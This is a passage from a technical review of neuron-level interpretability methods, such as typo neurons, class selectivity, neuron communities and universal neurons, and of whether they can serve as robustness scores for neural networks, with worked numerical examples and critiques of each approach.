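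The SST-2 result is a problem for the proposed link because a stable ranking evidently doesn't guarantee robust answers. T5's correlation there was at least 0.57 and RoBERTa's was close to zero, yet the two models were about equally inaccurate on the adversarial reviews (45.4% and 45.3%).

High neuron predictivity on adversarial text doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate. On all three adversarial sets, almost every neuron's predictivity was higher than the model's accuracy. This is partly because the formula reverses the votes of neurons that are wrong more than half the time, so predictivity cannot fall below 50%. But Ackermann and Ohmer found the same pattern when they did not reverse any votes. They suggest that the model may not rely on some of its predictive neurons.

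With only two models, any property that differs between T5 and RoBERTa will appear to be associated with robustness. Calculating the correlation also requires labeled adversarial examples, and anyone who has those can measure the model's accuracy on them directly. The correlation would be useful if, for example, its value on misspelled text predicted how much accuracy a model loses on paraphrases. Testing that would require many models and a set of attacks that were not built against any of them.

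### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, studied one kind of typo in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They asked each model to produce the word that matched a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that the model had answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the part that mattered most for the answer, which might give "a youneg swan".

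A typo also changes how the model divides the text into tokens. "Young" is one token, while "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". Tsuji and colleagues therefore made a third version of each definition with the correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelled one, for example by splitting "young" into "y" and "oung". A neuron's score is

average activation on misspelled text − the larger of its averages on clean text and on split text

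Typo neurons are the feed-forward neurons with the top 0.5% of scores. A neuron that averages 0.9 on misspelled text, 0.2 on clean text and 0.8 on split text scores only 0.1, because it responds mainly to the splitting. Finding typo neurons takes no training, and 100 definitions were enough to find them for the ablation experiments. The table shows Gemma 2's accuracy on the remaining definitions when Tsuji and colleagues set neurons to zero.

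| Model | Text | Intact | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 2B | One typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| 9B | Clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| 9B | One typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| 27B | Clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 27B | One typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons in the three models lowered accuracy by 13, 3 and 4 points on misspelled text and by 16, 7 and 4 points on clean text. These neurons therefore matter at least as much on clean text, and Tsuji and colleagues infer that they also help with general grammar or word structure. The smaller effects are uncertain because each experiment ran only once. In the 9B model, switching off random neurons raised accuracy on misspelled text by three points, a change as large as the loss from switching off the typo neurons.

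The number of typo neurons cannot serve as a robustness score because the method always selects 0.5% of neurons. A score based on their strength would be ambiguous because, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot distinguish neurons that correct a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

The location of the typo neurons may indicate whether a model will handle a typo correctly. When Gemma 2 answered correctly despite a typo, more of these neurons were between about 20% and 40% of the way through the network. When the typo led to a wrong answer in the 9B and 27B models, more of them were in the earliest layers. However, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many typo neurons in their last layers, where Gemma 2 has few, so a rule based on Gemma 2's layers might misjudge those models. The accuracy of the intact models already shows that the larger versions of Gemma 2 handle typos better.

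### Helpful in one task, harmful in another

Other researchers have found neurons tied to particular tasks without using soft prompts. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong selected such neurons with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each neuron would affect the model's performance on examples of the task. They then switched these neurons off and confirmed that they were closely connected with the task.

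How much such lists differ between tasks depends on how researchers make them. *SelectInfer* (2026), a paper on running language models on personal devices by loading only some of their neurons, selects neurons by activity alone. For each task, it recorded the most active 40% of neurons in each of ten batches of ten prompts. The average overlap between batches from the same task ranged from 58.6% for questions about everyday physics to 69.5% for news summaries, so a new batch changed a sizable part of the list. Between tasks, the overlap was only 24% to 26%. If these figures are Jaccard overlaps, two random selections of 40% would score 25%, so the lists for different tasks would be no more alike than random selections.

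In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026), Li, Pang and colleagues argue that earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Song and colleagues on whether language models contain task-specific neurons, considered only neurons that help performance on a task. Their method, NeuronLLM, also looks for neurons that hinder it.

NeuronLLM presents four-option multiple-choice questions with the options in three different orders, which reduces the effect of lucky guesses. For each neuron, it estimates how the probability of the correct option changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value in 16 steps. It adds up these estimates over the three orders and five example questions, and discards neurons that are among the most helpful for one question and the most harmful for another. It labels the 100 remaining neurons with the highest totals "good"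 for the task and the 100 with the lowest "bad". The method trains nothing and uses only five labeled questions, far fewer than prompt tuning needs.

To test their selection of neurons, the researchers changed 100 neurons at a time in three models from 2023 and measured accuracy on tasks ranging from recognizing names to common-sense reasoning. Setting good neurons to zero and doubling bad ones lowered the accuracy of LLaMA 2 7B by an average of 51.4% of its original value. Doubling good neurons and setting bad ones to zero raised it by 16.7%. A model that started at 60% would fall to 29% or rise to 70%. Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried 11 mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best.

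A drop on one task could reflect damage to the whole model, since Qin and colleagues found that altering a few neurons can severely impair a model's language abilities. NeuronLLM found some neurons that affected all four tasks. After excluding these, it found that suppressing the remaining neurons mainly affected the task they were identified for, which supports the idea that many of them are task-specific.

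They also found that the same neuron can help on one task and hurt on another, which makes it hard to combine its effects into one score. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.04 on sentiment questions and lowers it by 0.04 on common-sense questions. Its average effect is zero, so a ranking by average effect would treat it as unimportant, although switching it off would change the results on both tasks. Ranking by the size of the effect would give the neuron a score of 0.04, but the score wouldn't show that switching it off would help on one task and hurt on the other.

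### Groups of neurons without preset tasks

Perhaps the dependence on tasks comes from how researchers search. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual order by first looking for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly matter together, then working out what each group does.

They ran ten million passages through the model, mostly from educational websites, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the end of each passage, they scored every feed-forward neuron by

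|activation × change in the log probability of the model's preferred next token per unit of activation|

and recorded the top five in each layer. They connected two neurons if both were in the top five far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. An algorithm then divided this network of connections into groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities. The procedure needs no labels, no probe and no soft prompt.

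They tested the groups on another ten million passages. Their measure of change was the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention, which is zero if nothing changes. A group explains part of a prediction if it passes three tests in some set of layers:

- Switching off the group changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Switching off all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers changes it little (at most 0.2).
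- Switching off the group and the others together changes it substantially, which shows that the layers matter for this prediction.

In the second and third tests, a few neurons that are important for a large share of all text stay on.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". In one passage ending in "play an", the intact model's top prediction was "essential", but without the six neurons it was "crucial". Across 8,000 passages ending in "an", removing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six neurons and four that are always active, out of the 86,016 in the six layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

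The group also shows why ablating neurons one at a time can mislead. With the rest of the feed-forward neurons in these layers off, removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing a particular three of them together raised it to 2.20. Testing each neuron alone would have suggested that none of them mattered. Other groups lack this backup. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

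Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups, but only 10.3% of the new passages had at least one group that passed the tests. The figure falls to 8.7% if a group must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% if it must account for twelve. Even on the covered passages, a group explains only what certain layers contribute to the prediction. Some of the coverage doesn't depend on finding the right groups, since groups with shuffled members still covered 2.9% of passages in a smaller experiment, compared with 9.9% for the real groups.

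The remaining 90% may involve computations spread over many neurons, or small groups that the method missed. The method examines only the last position in each passage, so it cannot find neurons that work together across several words. Within each division of the network, it also assigns a neuron to only one group, although a neuron may have several roles. Researchers do not have to choose a task, but the groups depend on the collection of text they choose instead.

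The groups it did find mostly handle small, frequent choices. A language model labeled 42% of them as completing common phrases such as "each other" and nearly 20% as suppressing a particular word. It labeled only 3.7% as retrieving facts, copying from the text or doing calculations.

Shilov and colleagues studied one model and did not alter its inputs to measure robustness, but their groups of neurons would allow such an experiment without task labels. A researcher could add typos to the earlier words of passages ending in "an", then check whether the six neurons still pass the three tests and whether the model still chooses a word that starts with a vowel. A failure would point to specific neurons, which a test based only on outputs can't do. But the result would apply only to the choice of a word after "an", and the method has so far produced few groups for the calculations and factual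 answers that benchmarks such as Brittlebench use to measure robustness.

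## Class selectivity and other methods that retrain the model

Finding skill neurons requires training new soft prompts but leaves the model's weights fixed. *SYNAPSE*'s criticism about retraining best fits other neuron-level research, which does change the weights. Researchers retrain a network either to test whether a property of its neurons causes robustness or to make the network more robust. The property they have studied most closely this way is class selectivity, which measures how strongly a neuron favors one class of input, such as pictures of dogs.

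### The selectivity of one neuron

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the measure from neuroscience. They studied networks that classify images, where a neuron is usually a whole channel whose activation they average over all positions in the image. Let μ_max be the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest its average over all the other classes. Then

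selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A neuron whose activation averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

A neuron with a low score can still be informative. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 on five of ten classes and 0 on the other five. It divides the classes perfectly into two halves, but its selectivity is only 0.38.

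### Removing neurons at random

Morcos and colleagues first asked whether a network that has memorized its training images depends more on individual neurons than one that has learned a general pattern. To force memorization, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a picture of a cat might be labeled "truck". They then set more and more neurons to zero, in random order, and recorded accuracy on the training images. The area under the resulting curve summarizes how well the network withstands losing neurons. Here are invented accuracies for two networks.

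| Neurons removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 0.68 |
| Network B | 100% | 60% | 25% | 12% | 10% | 0.38 |

Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as random neurons were removed than networks trained on true labels. This held for a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The proposed reason is that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly removed neuron is more likely to be one that its predictions depend on.

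The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. The rank correlation between a network's area and its accuracy on new images was 0.914. They also repeatedly drew 48 of the settings at random and picked the one with the largest area. The chosen setting was among the five most accurate 83% of the time, and its accuracy was on average about one percentage point below the best available.

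This measure looked like a neuron-level way to compare models. It gives one number per network, works on a trained network, and needs no images beyond the training set. Morcos and colleagues suggested it for cases where labeled data is too scarce to set some aside for testing.

However, the area predicted accuracy on ordinary new images from the same source, which does not measure input robustness. Morcos and colleagues left tests on data from a different source to future research. All 192 networks also used the same dataset, and predictors of this kind often fail in other settings. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tested eight single-number metrics and found that none consistently ranked networks correctly across its settings.

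The training method can also distort the area. Dropout switches off a random share of neurons at each training step. Networks trained with dropout to memorize shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the share of neurons removed exceeded the share dropped in training, after which accuracy fell quickly. A network can achieve this by keeping just enough copies of what it has memorized, so a larger area may reflect dropout rather than better learning.

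### Selective neurons are not the important ones

If a network relied mainly on its selective neurons, removing them should harm its performance most. In the digit network, Morcos and colleagues found almost no relation between a neuron's selectivity and the harm from removing it (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers.

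Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides much of the damage from removing a neuron. They confirmed that removing one neuron barely changes overall accuracy, but found that it sharply lowers accuracy on some classes.

The importance of selective neurons also changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity in the early and middle layers rises steeply in the first few passes through the data and then subsides. Removing selective neurons from these layers did much more harm during that phase than later. The paper describes those left in a trained network as a vestige of early training.

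### Training for and against selectivity

Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. It removes a neuron from a network whose other neurons learned to work with it, and duplicates can hide the effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

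loss = −log P(correct label) − α × (average selectivity)

The added loss term averages selectivity within each layer and then across layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, for example, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so the network can reduce its loss by becoming less selective. The experiments used 20 networks for each value of α, each trained from a different random starting point.

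Setting α to −1 in ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy returned to its original level. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about two points of accuracy when selectivity fell to a twentieth of its usual value. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested, and with α = 5 the accuracy of ResNet18 dropped to about 25%.

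The penalty might have moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too.

### Opposite effects on two kinds of altered image

These experiments used ordinary images. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested the same kind of networks on altered images. The natural corruptions included noise, blur and changes in brightness, each at five levels of severity. The adversarial attacks were FGSM, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, and PGD, which repeats this in many small steps.

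Lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions, increasing accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images by as much as 4%. Part of this gain could reflect better accuracy on clean images, but lower selectivity also raised the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy for 12 of 15 types of corruption on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of 19 on CIFAR-10.

Lower selectivity made the networks more vulnerable to both attacks. A longer paper, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), found the same opposing effects in a 50-layer network. It also covers ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers.

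| Images | Networks trained to be less selective | Networks trained to be more selective |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruptions | More accurate (17% at best, up from 13.5%) | No change at first, then less accurate |
| Strong FGSM and PGD attacks | Less accurate | More accurate |
| ImageNet-A | About the same | About the same |

The percentages are for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. Even the best of these networks misclassified most corrupted images. The ordering of the networks is clear only under strong attacks, because highly selective networks start with lower accuracy on clean images.

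The relationship also held in reverse, when training for robustness changed selectivity. AugMix, a training method that mixes randomly altered versions of each image, lowered selectivity slightly. Training on PGD images raised it, and stronger attacks during training raised it further.

A simplified case shows how spreading information over many neurons can help with corruption but not with attacks. Suppose a network's decision depends on the average of 100 neurons, and blur shifts each of them up or down by 1 at random. Most of the shifts cancel out, so the average typically moves by only 0.1. If the decision depended on one neuron, that neuron's value would still shift by 1. But an attacker who can push all 100 neurons by 1 in the same direction moves the average by 1, as much as if the decision depended on one neuron.

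Less selective networks did worse under attack. Leavitt and Morcos found that a small change in the image altered the output of these networks more. Their neurons were also more uniformly sensitive, both from one image to the next and, in most layers, from one neuron to another. They suggest that this uniformity gives an attacker more neurons to exploit.

### What the reversal does to a single score

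Suppose a developer measures an average selectivity of 0.22 in one network and 0.35 in another. If the 2020 results apply, the first should be more robust to blur and the second to a strong attack. A score that treats low selectivity as a sign of robustness would rank the networks correctly for blur but wrongly for attacks, and a score that favors high selectivity would do the opposite. Neither score would be useful for photographs like those in ImageNet-A.

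Selectivity could still support separate predictions for corruptions and attacks, but equal differences in selectivity wouldn't mean equal differences in robustness. When Leavitt and Morcos raised α from 0 to 1, ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted inputs stayed roughly level, and it fell only at higher values of α.

The added loss term may affect robustness through something other than selectivity. For example, it also altered how sensitive the output was to small changes in the image. The experiments show that training against selectivity changes robustness, but not that networks whose selectivity differs for another reason, such as architecture, will differ in robustness in the same way.

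### Neurons as a guide for repair

NeuRIT retrains retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents to answer a question, to make them less easily misled by irrelevant documents. In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) first look for feed-forward neurons involved in handling relevant and irrelevant documents, then use the neurons' locations to decide which parts of the model to train.

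They paired each of 389 questions with a relevant document, an irrelevant one and a proposed answer. The model had to say whether the answer could be derived from the document. A neuron's score for a document is

(activation with the document − activation with the question alone) × average sensitivity

where sensitivity is the change in the probability of the model's answer per unit of activation, averaged over 20 steps between the two activations. If a document raises a neuron's activation from 0.2 to 0.7 and the average sensitivity is 0.1, the score is 0.05.

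For each question and document, they kept the 20 highest-scoring neurons. In Llama 3 8B, this gave 7,380 neurons for relevant documents and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, with 6,240 on both lists (a Jaccard overlap of 0.76). From these lists, they then kept the 100 most frequent neurons found only with relevant documents, the 100 most frequent found only with irrelevant ones, and 30 found with both.

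Training then has two stages. In the first, the model learns to produce no text when all the documents are irrelevant, and only the weights of the 100 "irrelevant" neurons change. In the second, it learns to summarize the useful parts of mixed documents. This stage changes the weights of all three groups of neurons and every weight in the three layers where the irrelevant and shared neurons are most concentrated. In Llama 3 8B, these are layers 29 to 31, close to the output.

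The next table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 62.1% |
| NeuRIT | 68.5% |
| Layers chosen using random neurons | 63.7% |
| Second stage trains only the selected neurons | 61.8% |
| Second stage trains only the selected layers | 68.2% |

When the documents didn't contain the answer, NeuRIT improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points on the three sets of questions tested. Nearly all of the overall gain depends on training the three layers, since training the individual neurons in the second stage adds only 0.3 points. The neurons seem useful mainly for finding the right layers. Comparing NeuRIT with a simple rule, such as always training three layers near the output, would show how much the search for neurons contributes.

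The procedure also improved average accuracy in four other models, so it can be used to repair more than one model. It has to be repeated from the start for each model because the "irrelevant" neurons are in different places. In Llama 2 13B, for example, many of them are in layers 8 to 13. For Llama 3 8B, the whole process took about 17 hours on one high-end graphics processor, including 4.5 hours for the two training stages.

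### Scoring a finished model

These uses of retraining do not score an existing model. Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks with a modified loss and compared the groups, which let them show that the loss term caused the change. Their accuracy figures apply to those networks, not to a model that a developer already has. Repeating the experiment on a large language model would mean training it many times. The same problem affects *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), which removes groups of weights and retrains the network to find out how much they matter, and methods that train several copies of a model to find neurons they share.

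NeuRIT produces a different model. Lee and colleagues measure its robustness by counting correct answers before and after training, which requires no information about neurons. The neurons don't provide a robustness score either, because their number is fixed in advance, as with typo neurons, and the strength of their responses isn't used to predict how often a model will be misled.

One reply is that the retraining needs to happen only once. After experiments have established how selectivity relates to robustness, anyone can measure a finished model's selectivity by running labeled examples through it and averaging the activations. Researchers already do this. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) applies the measure to image models trained without labels, and *Feature contamination* (2024) applies a variant to two versions of CLIP. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent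 Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examines neuron selectivity in finished models, including the language model Pythia-6.9B.

This answers the criticism about retraining, at least for selectivity and the ablation curve, but the scores are still hard to compare. *Feature contamination* replaces μ_rest with the average over all classes, including the highest. The neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else then scores 0.43 if there are ten classes and 0.20 if there are two, whereas the original formula gives 0.5 in both cases. The original formula, however, assumes that activations are never negative, and in many recent models they can be. A neuron that averages 0.3 on one class and −0.1 on the rest would score 2, although the maximum is supposed to be 1.

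Selectivity also depends on which classes are chosen, just as the linguistic rankings depend on their labels, so the criticism in *SYNAPSE* about depending on one task still applies. Unlike an image classifier, a language model that answers open questions doesn't come with a list of classes.

Most importantly, the relation between selectivity and robustness is known only for a few networks. Leavitt and Morcos proposed selectivity as a measure of robustness but warned that their results might not extend beyond the convolutional image classifiers they studied. Researchers could test the idea further without retraining any models. They could measure selectivity in a few dozen existing image models of different designs and check whether it predicts how much accuracy each loses to blur or to an attack, beyond what its accuracy on clean images predicts.

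## Finding matching neurons in separately trained models

Measuring class selectivity requires labeled classes, but researchers can also look for important neurons without labels. If several separately trained models each contain a neuron that responds to the same inputs, those neurons probably do something useful. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to rank the neurons of translation models.

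### Ranking a neuron by its best match

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language, and the other three copied English sentences. They trained the three models for each task on different sets of 500,000 sentences. A neuron here is one of the 500 outputs of the top layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence.

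They ran the same text through all the models and correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other models. They ignored the sign of the correlation. Ignoring it matters because a neuron can reappear with the opposite sign, as the sentiment neuron did when Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new copy of its network. A neuron's MaxCorr score is its highest correlation with any neuron in any other model. For its MinCorr score, they found its highest correlation in each of the other models and kept the lowest of these. Here are invented values for two neurons in a set of three models.

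| Neuron in model 1 | Best match in model 2 | Best match in model 3 | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

MaxCorr ranks A first because one other model has a very similar neuron, while MinCorr ranks B higher because both other models have a fairly good match for it. LinReg predicts a neuron's activation from all the neurons of another model and ranks the most predictable ones first. SVCCA ranks combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

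Because the method doesn't use labels, it can find neurons that nobody would have thought to look for. One highly ranked neuron responded to numbers at the start of a sentence, as in a numbered list, but not to numbers elsewhere.

The scores depend on which other models are in the set. One neuron in an English–Arabic model distinguished the present tense from the past. Its best match in a French model had a correlation of 0.69, but its best match in the models that only copied English had a correlation of 0.33, probably because copying a sentence doesn't require knowing its tense. If the neuron had been compared only with the copying models, its MaxCorr score would have been less than half as high.

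### Erasing neurons and changing translations

To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues set neurons to zero and measured the drop in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points when neurons were ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. Erasing the top five SVCCA combinations lowered it by 15 points.

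Many of the top neurons encode basic information. A word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variation in activation for the first neuron in the MaxCorr ranking, and the word's identity explained 94% for the third. A model that loses information about word position will translate all text badly, so a large drop in BLEU is not evidence that the model is especially vulnerable to typos or paraphrase.

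They then tried to control the grammar of translations by setting neurons to chosen values. The table gives the best success rates for the English–Spanish model.

| Intended change | Neurons changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

At the best setting for tense, translation quality fell by about 2 BLEU points. A change counted as a success if the translated word had the intended property, even if the translation was otherwise wrong. For example, a strong enough change turned "The interested parties" into "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular, as intended, but makes no sense.

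Unlike the ranking, this experiment required labels. The researchers chose the neurons that best predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word, not those with the best matches in other models. The results show that one neuron can influence a translation's grammar, but they don't test the match ranking.

### How many neurons match

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) counted matching feed-forward neurons under favorable conditions. They compared five copies of GPT-2 with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, and ran 100 million tokens through each. For every neuron in one copy, they calculated

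excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons)

The random mixtures show how high a correlation can get without a true match. If a neuron's correlation with its best matches averages 0.80 and its correlation with the mixtures averages 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

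Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) met this standard. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. For example, 18 of the 26 letters each had a universal neuron that responded to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues took the low totals as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. The remaining neurons may carry the same information in every copy, but in different combinations.

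They acknowledge that no principled cutoff exists, and the choice matters a great deal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar measure to five copies of GPT-2 small, using 5 million tokens and three cutoffs. It measured the share of universal neurons at three points in training.

| Training so far | Cutoff of 0.6 | Cutoff of 0.5 | Cutoff of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
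| 100,000 steps | 2.0% | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| 200,000 steps | 2.4% | 5.6% | 11.0% |
| 300,000 steps | 2.4% | 5.7% | 11.3% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the share of neurons counted as universal by almost four fifths, a far larger change than 200,000 steps of training produce. Most of the eventual total was already present at the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one measurement were still universal at the next, rising to over 90% in the last two layers.

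When Nandan and colleagues set the universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. They report that ablating all the non-universal neurons changed little. If so, the model hardly needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe. A control group the same size as the universal group would have been easier to interpret.

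### Larger models share a smaller fraction

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* extends the search to language models with up to 30 billion parameters. It defines Rosetta neurons as pairs of feed-forward neurons in two models that are each other's closest match, with no minimum correlation required. The models can come from different developers and use different tokenizers, because the method averages activations over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models.

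The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly in proportion to N^α, where N is the average number of neurons in the two models and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to 40% of what it was. The table shows the counts for pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random seed.

| Model | Neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share |
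|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Untrained versions of these models had only 51 to 143 such pairs, so few of the matches are due to chance. But the share for Pythia-160M is almost seven times the 1.26% that Gurnee and colleagues found by requiring a minimum correlation. A developer who reports the percentage of shared neurons therefore also has to report the matching rule and model size.

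The counts also changed unevenly early in training. The Pythia-160M pair had 5,192 Rosetta neurons after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, many more than at the end, and the number had nearly settled by step 25,000.

The ablation experiment on Pythia-160M had a better control than the one on GPT-2 small. The researchers set 2,672 Rosetta neurons to zero and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of other neurons from the same layers. Removing the Rosetta neurons made the model much worse at predicting text, which supports the idea that matching neurons are unusually important.

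All of the models in this study already existed, so the method can work without training several copies. Comparing one pair still took between 4 and 192 hours on a high-end graphics processor, depending on size. *SYNAPSE*'s criticism about retraining applies to the 18 translation models but not to a developer who can compare against a public model. The criticism about dependence on one task applies only weakly, since the researchers chose a collection of text, not a set of labels.

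Comparing counts across models is a greater problem. Among image models, DINOv2 followed the usual growth pattern, but its successor DINOv3 didn't. The paper proposes that DINOv3's training constrains its intermediate layers. A low count might therefore reflect the training method rather than a weakness.

### Two networks with the same function

These studies measured how much damage ablation does, not how well the models handle altered inputs. A simple construction shows that ablation damage can't stand in for input robustness in general, so a network that withstands the loss of its neurons isn't necessarily robust to typos.

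*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) describes how to enlarge a trained network without changing its outputs. The method copies a neuron, including its incoming weights, and divides the outgoing weights by the number of copies. For example, a neuron with activation max(0, x) and an outgoing weight of 1 can be replaced with two copies that each have an outgoing weight of ½. Suppose the original input gives x = 4, a typo lowers x to 1, and the network answers correctly if its output is above 1.5.

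| Input and intervention | One neuron | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 4 | ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4 |
| Input with a typo | 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |
| Original input, one neuron removed | 0 | ½ × 4 = 2 |

Both networks answer the original question correctly and answer incorrectly when it contains the typo. They give the same answers on all other inputs, so they are equally robust to input changes. But removing one neuron leaves the first network with no output, while it only halves the output of the second, which still answers correctly. With 100 copies of the neuron, removing one would reduce the output by only 1%.

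The copies don't have to share the outgoing weight equally. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) proves that only the total matters, so the weights could be 0.9 and 0.1. Removing one copy would then eliminate 90% of their combined output, and removing the other only 10%. An ablation ranking would put the two neurons far apart even though they have the same activation on every input.

Removing a fixed share of neurons instead of a fixed number doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network has ten neurons and keeps its answer only if at least half of one particular neuron's contribution remains. Removing 10% of the neurons at random means removing one, so the answer is lost 10% of the time. If all ten neurons are duplicated, removing 10% means removing two of 20, and the answer is lost only if both are copies of the crucial neuron, which happens about 0.5% of the time.

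Developers do use this construction. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses it to grow a smaller language model into a larger one, adding a little noise so that the copies can diverge during further training. Right after the expansion, an ablation test could show a large gain in robustness even though the model would make almost exactly the same mistakes as before.

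### Rescaling a neuron

Rescaling changes other neuron-level scores. A ReLU neuron replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so multiplying its incoming weights by 10 multiplies its activation by 10. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then leaves the network's function unchanged (*Relative Flatness and Generalization*, 2020). If the neuron also adds a constant to its sum, that constant must be multiplied by 10 too, as in the formula in *ElliCE* (2026).

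| Quantity for x = 4 | Original neuron | Rescaled neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 1 | 10 |
| Activation | 4 | 40 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Output with the neuron set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output if the activation rises by 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Setting the neuron to zero has the same effect in both networks, so rescaling doesn't affect that test, but it changes any score that depends on the size of the activation. The rescaled neuron would rank higher in a list of the most active neurons, get ten times the Probeless score, and pass an activation threshold that the original might not reach. Noise of a fixed size, which Wang and colleagues added to skill neurons, would have a tenth of the effect.

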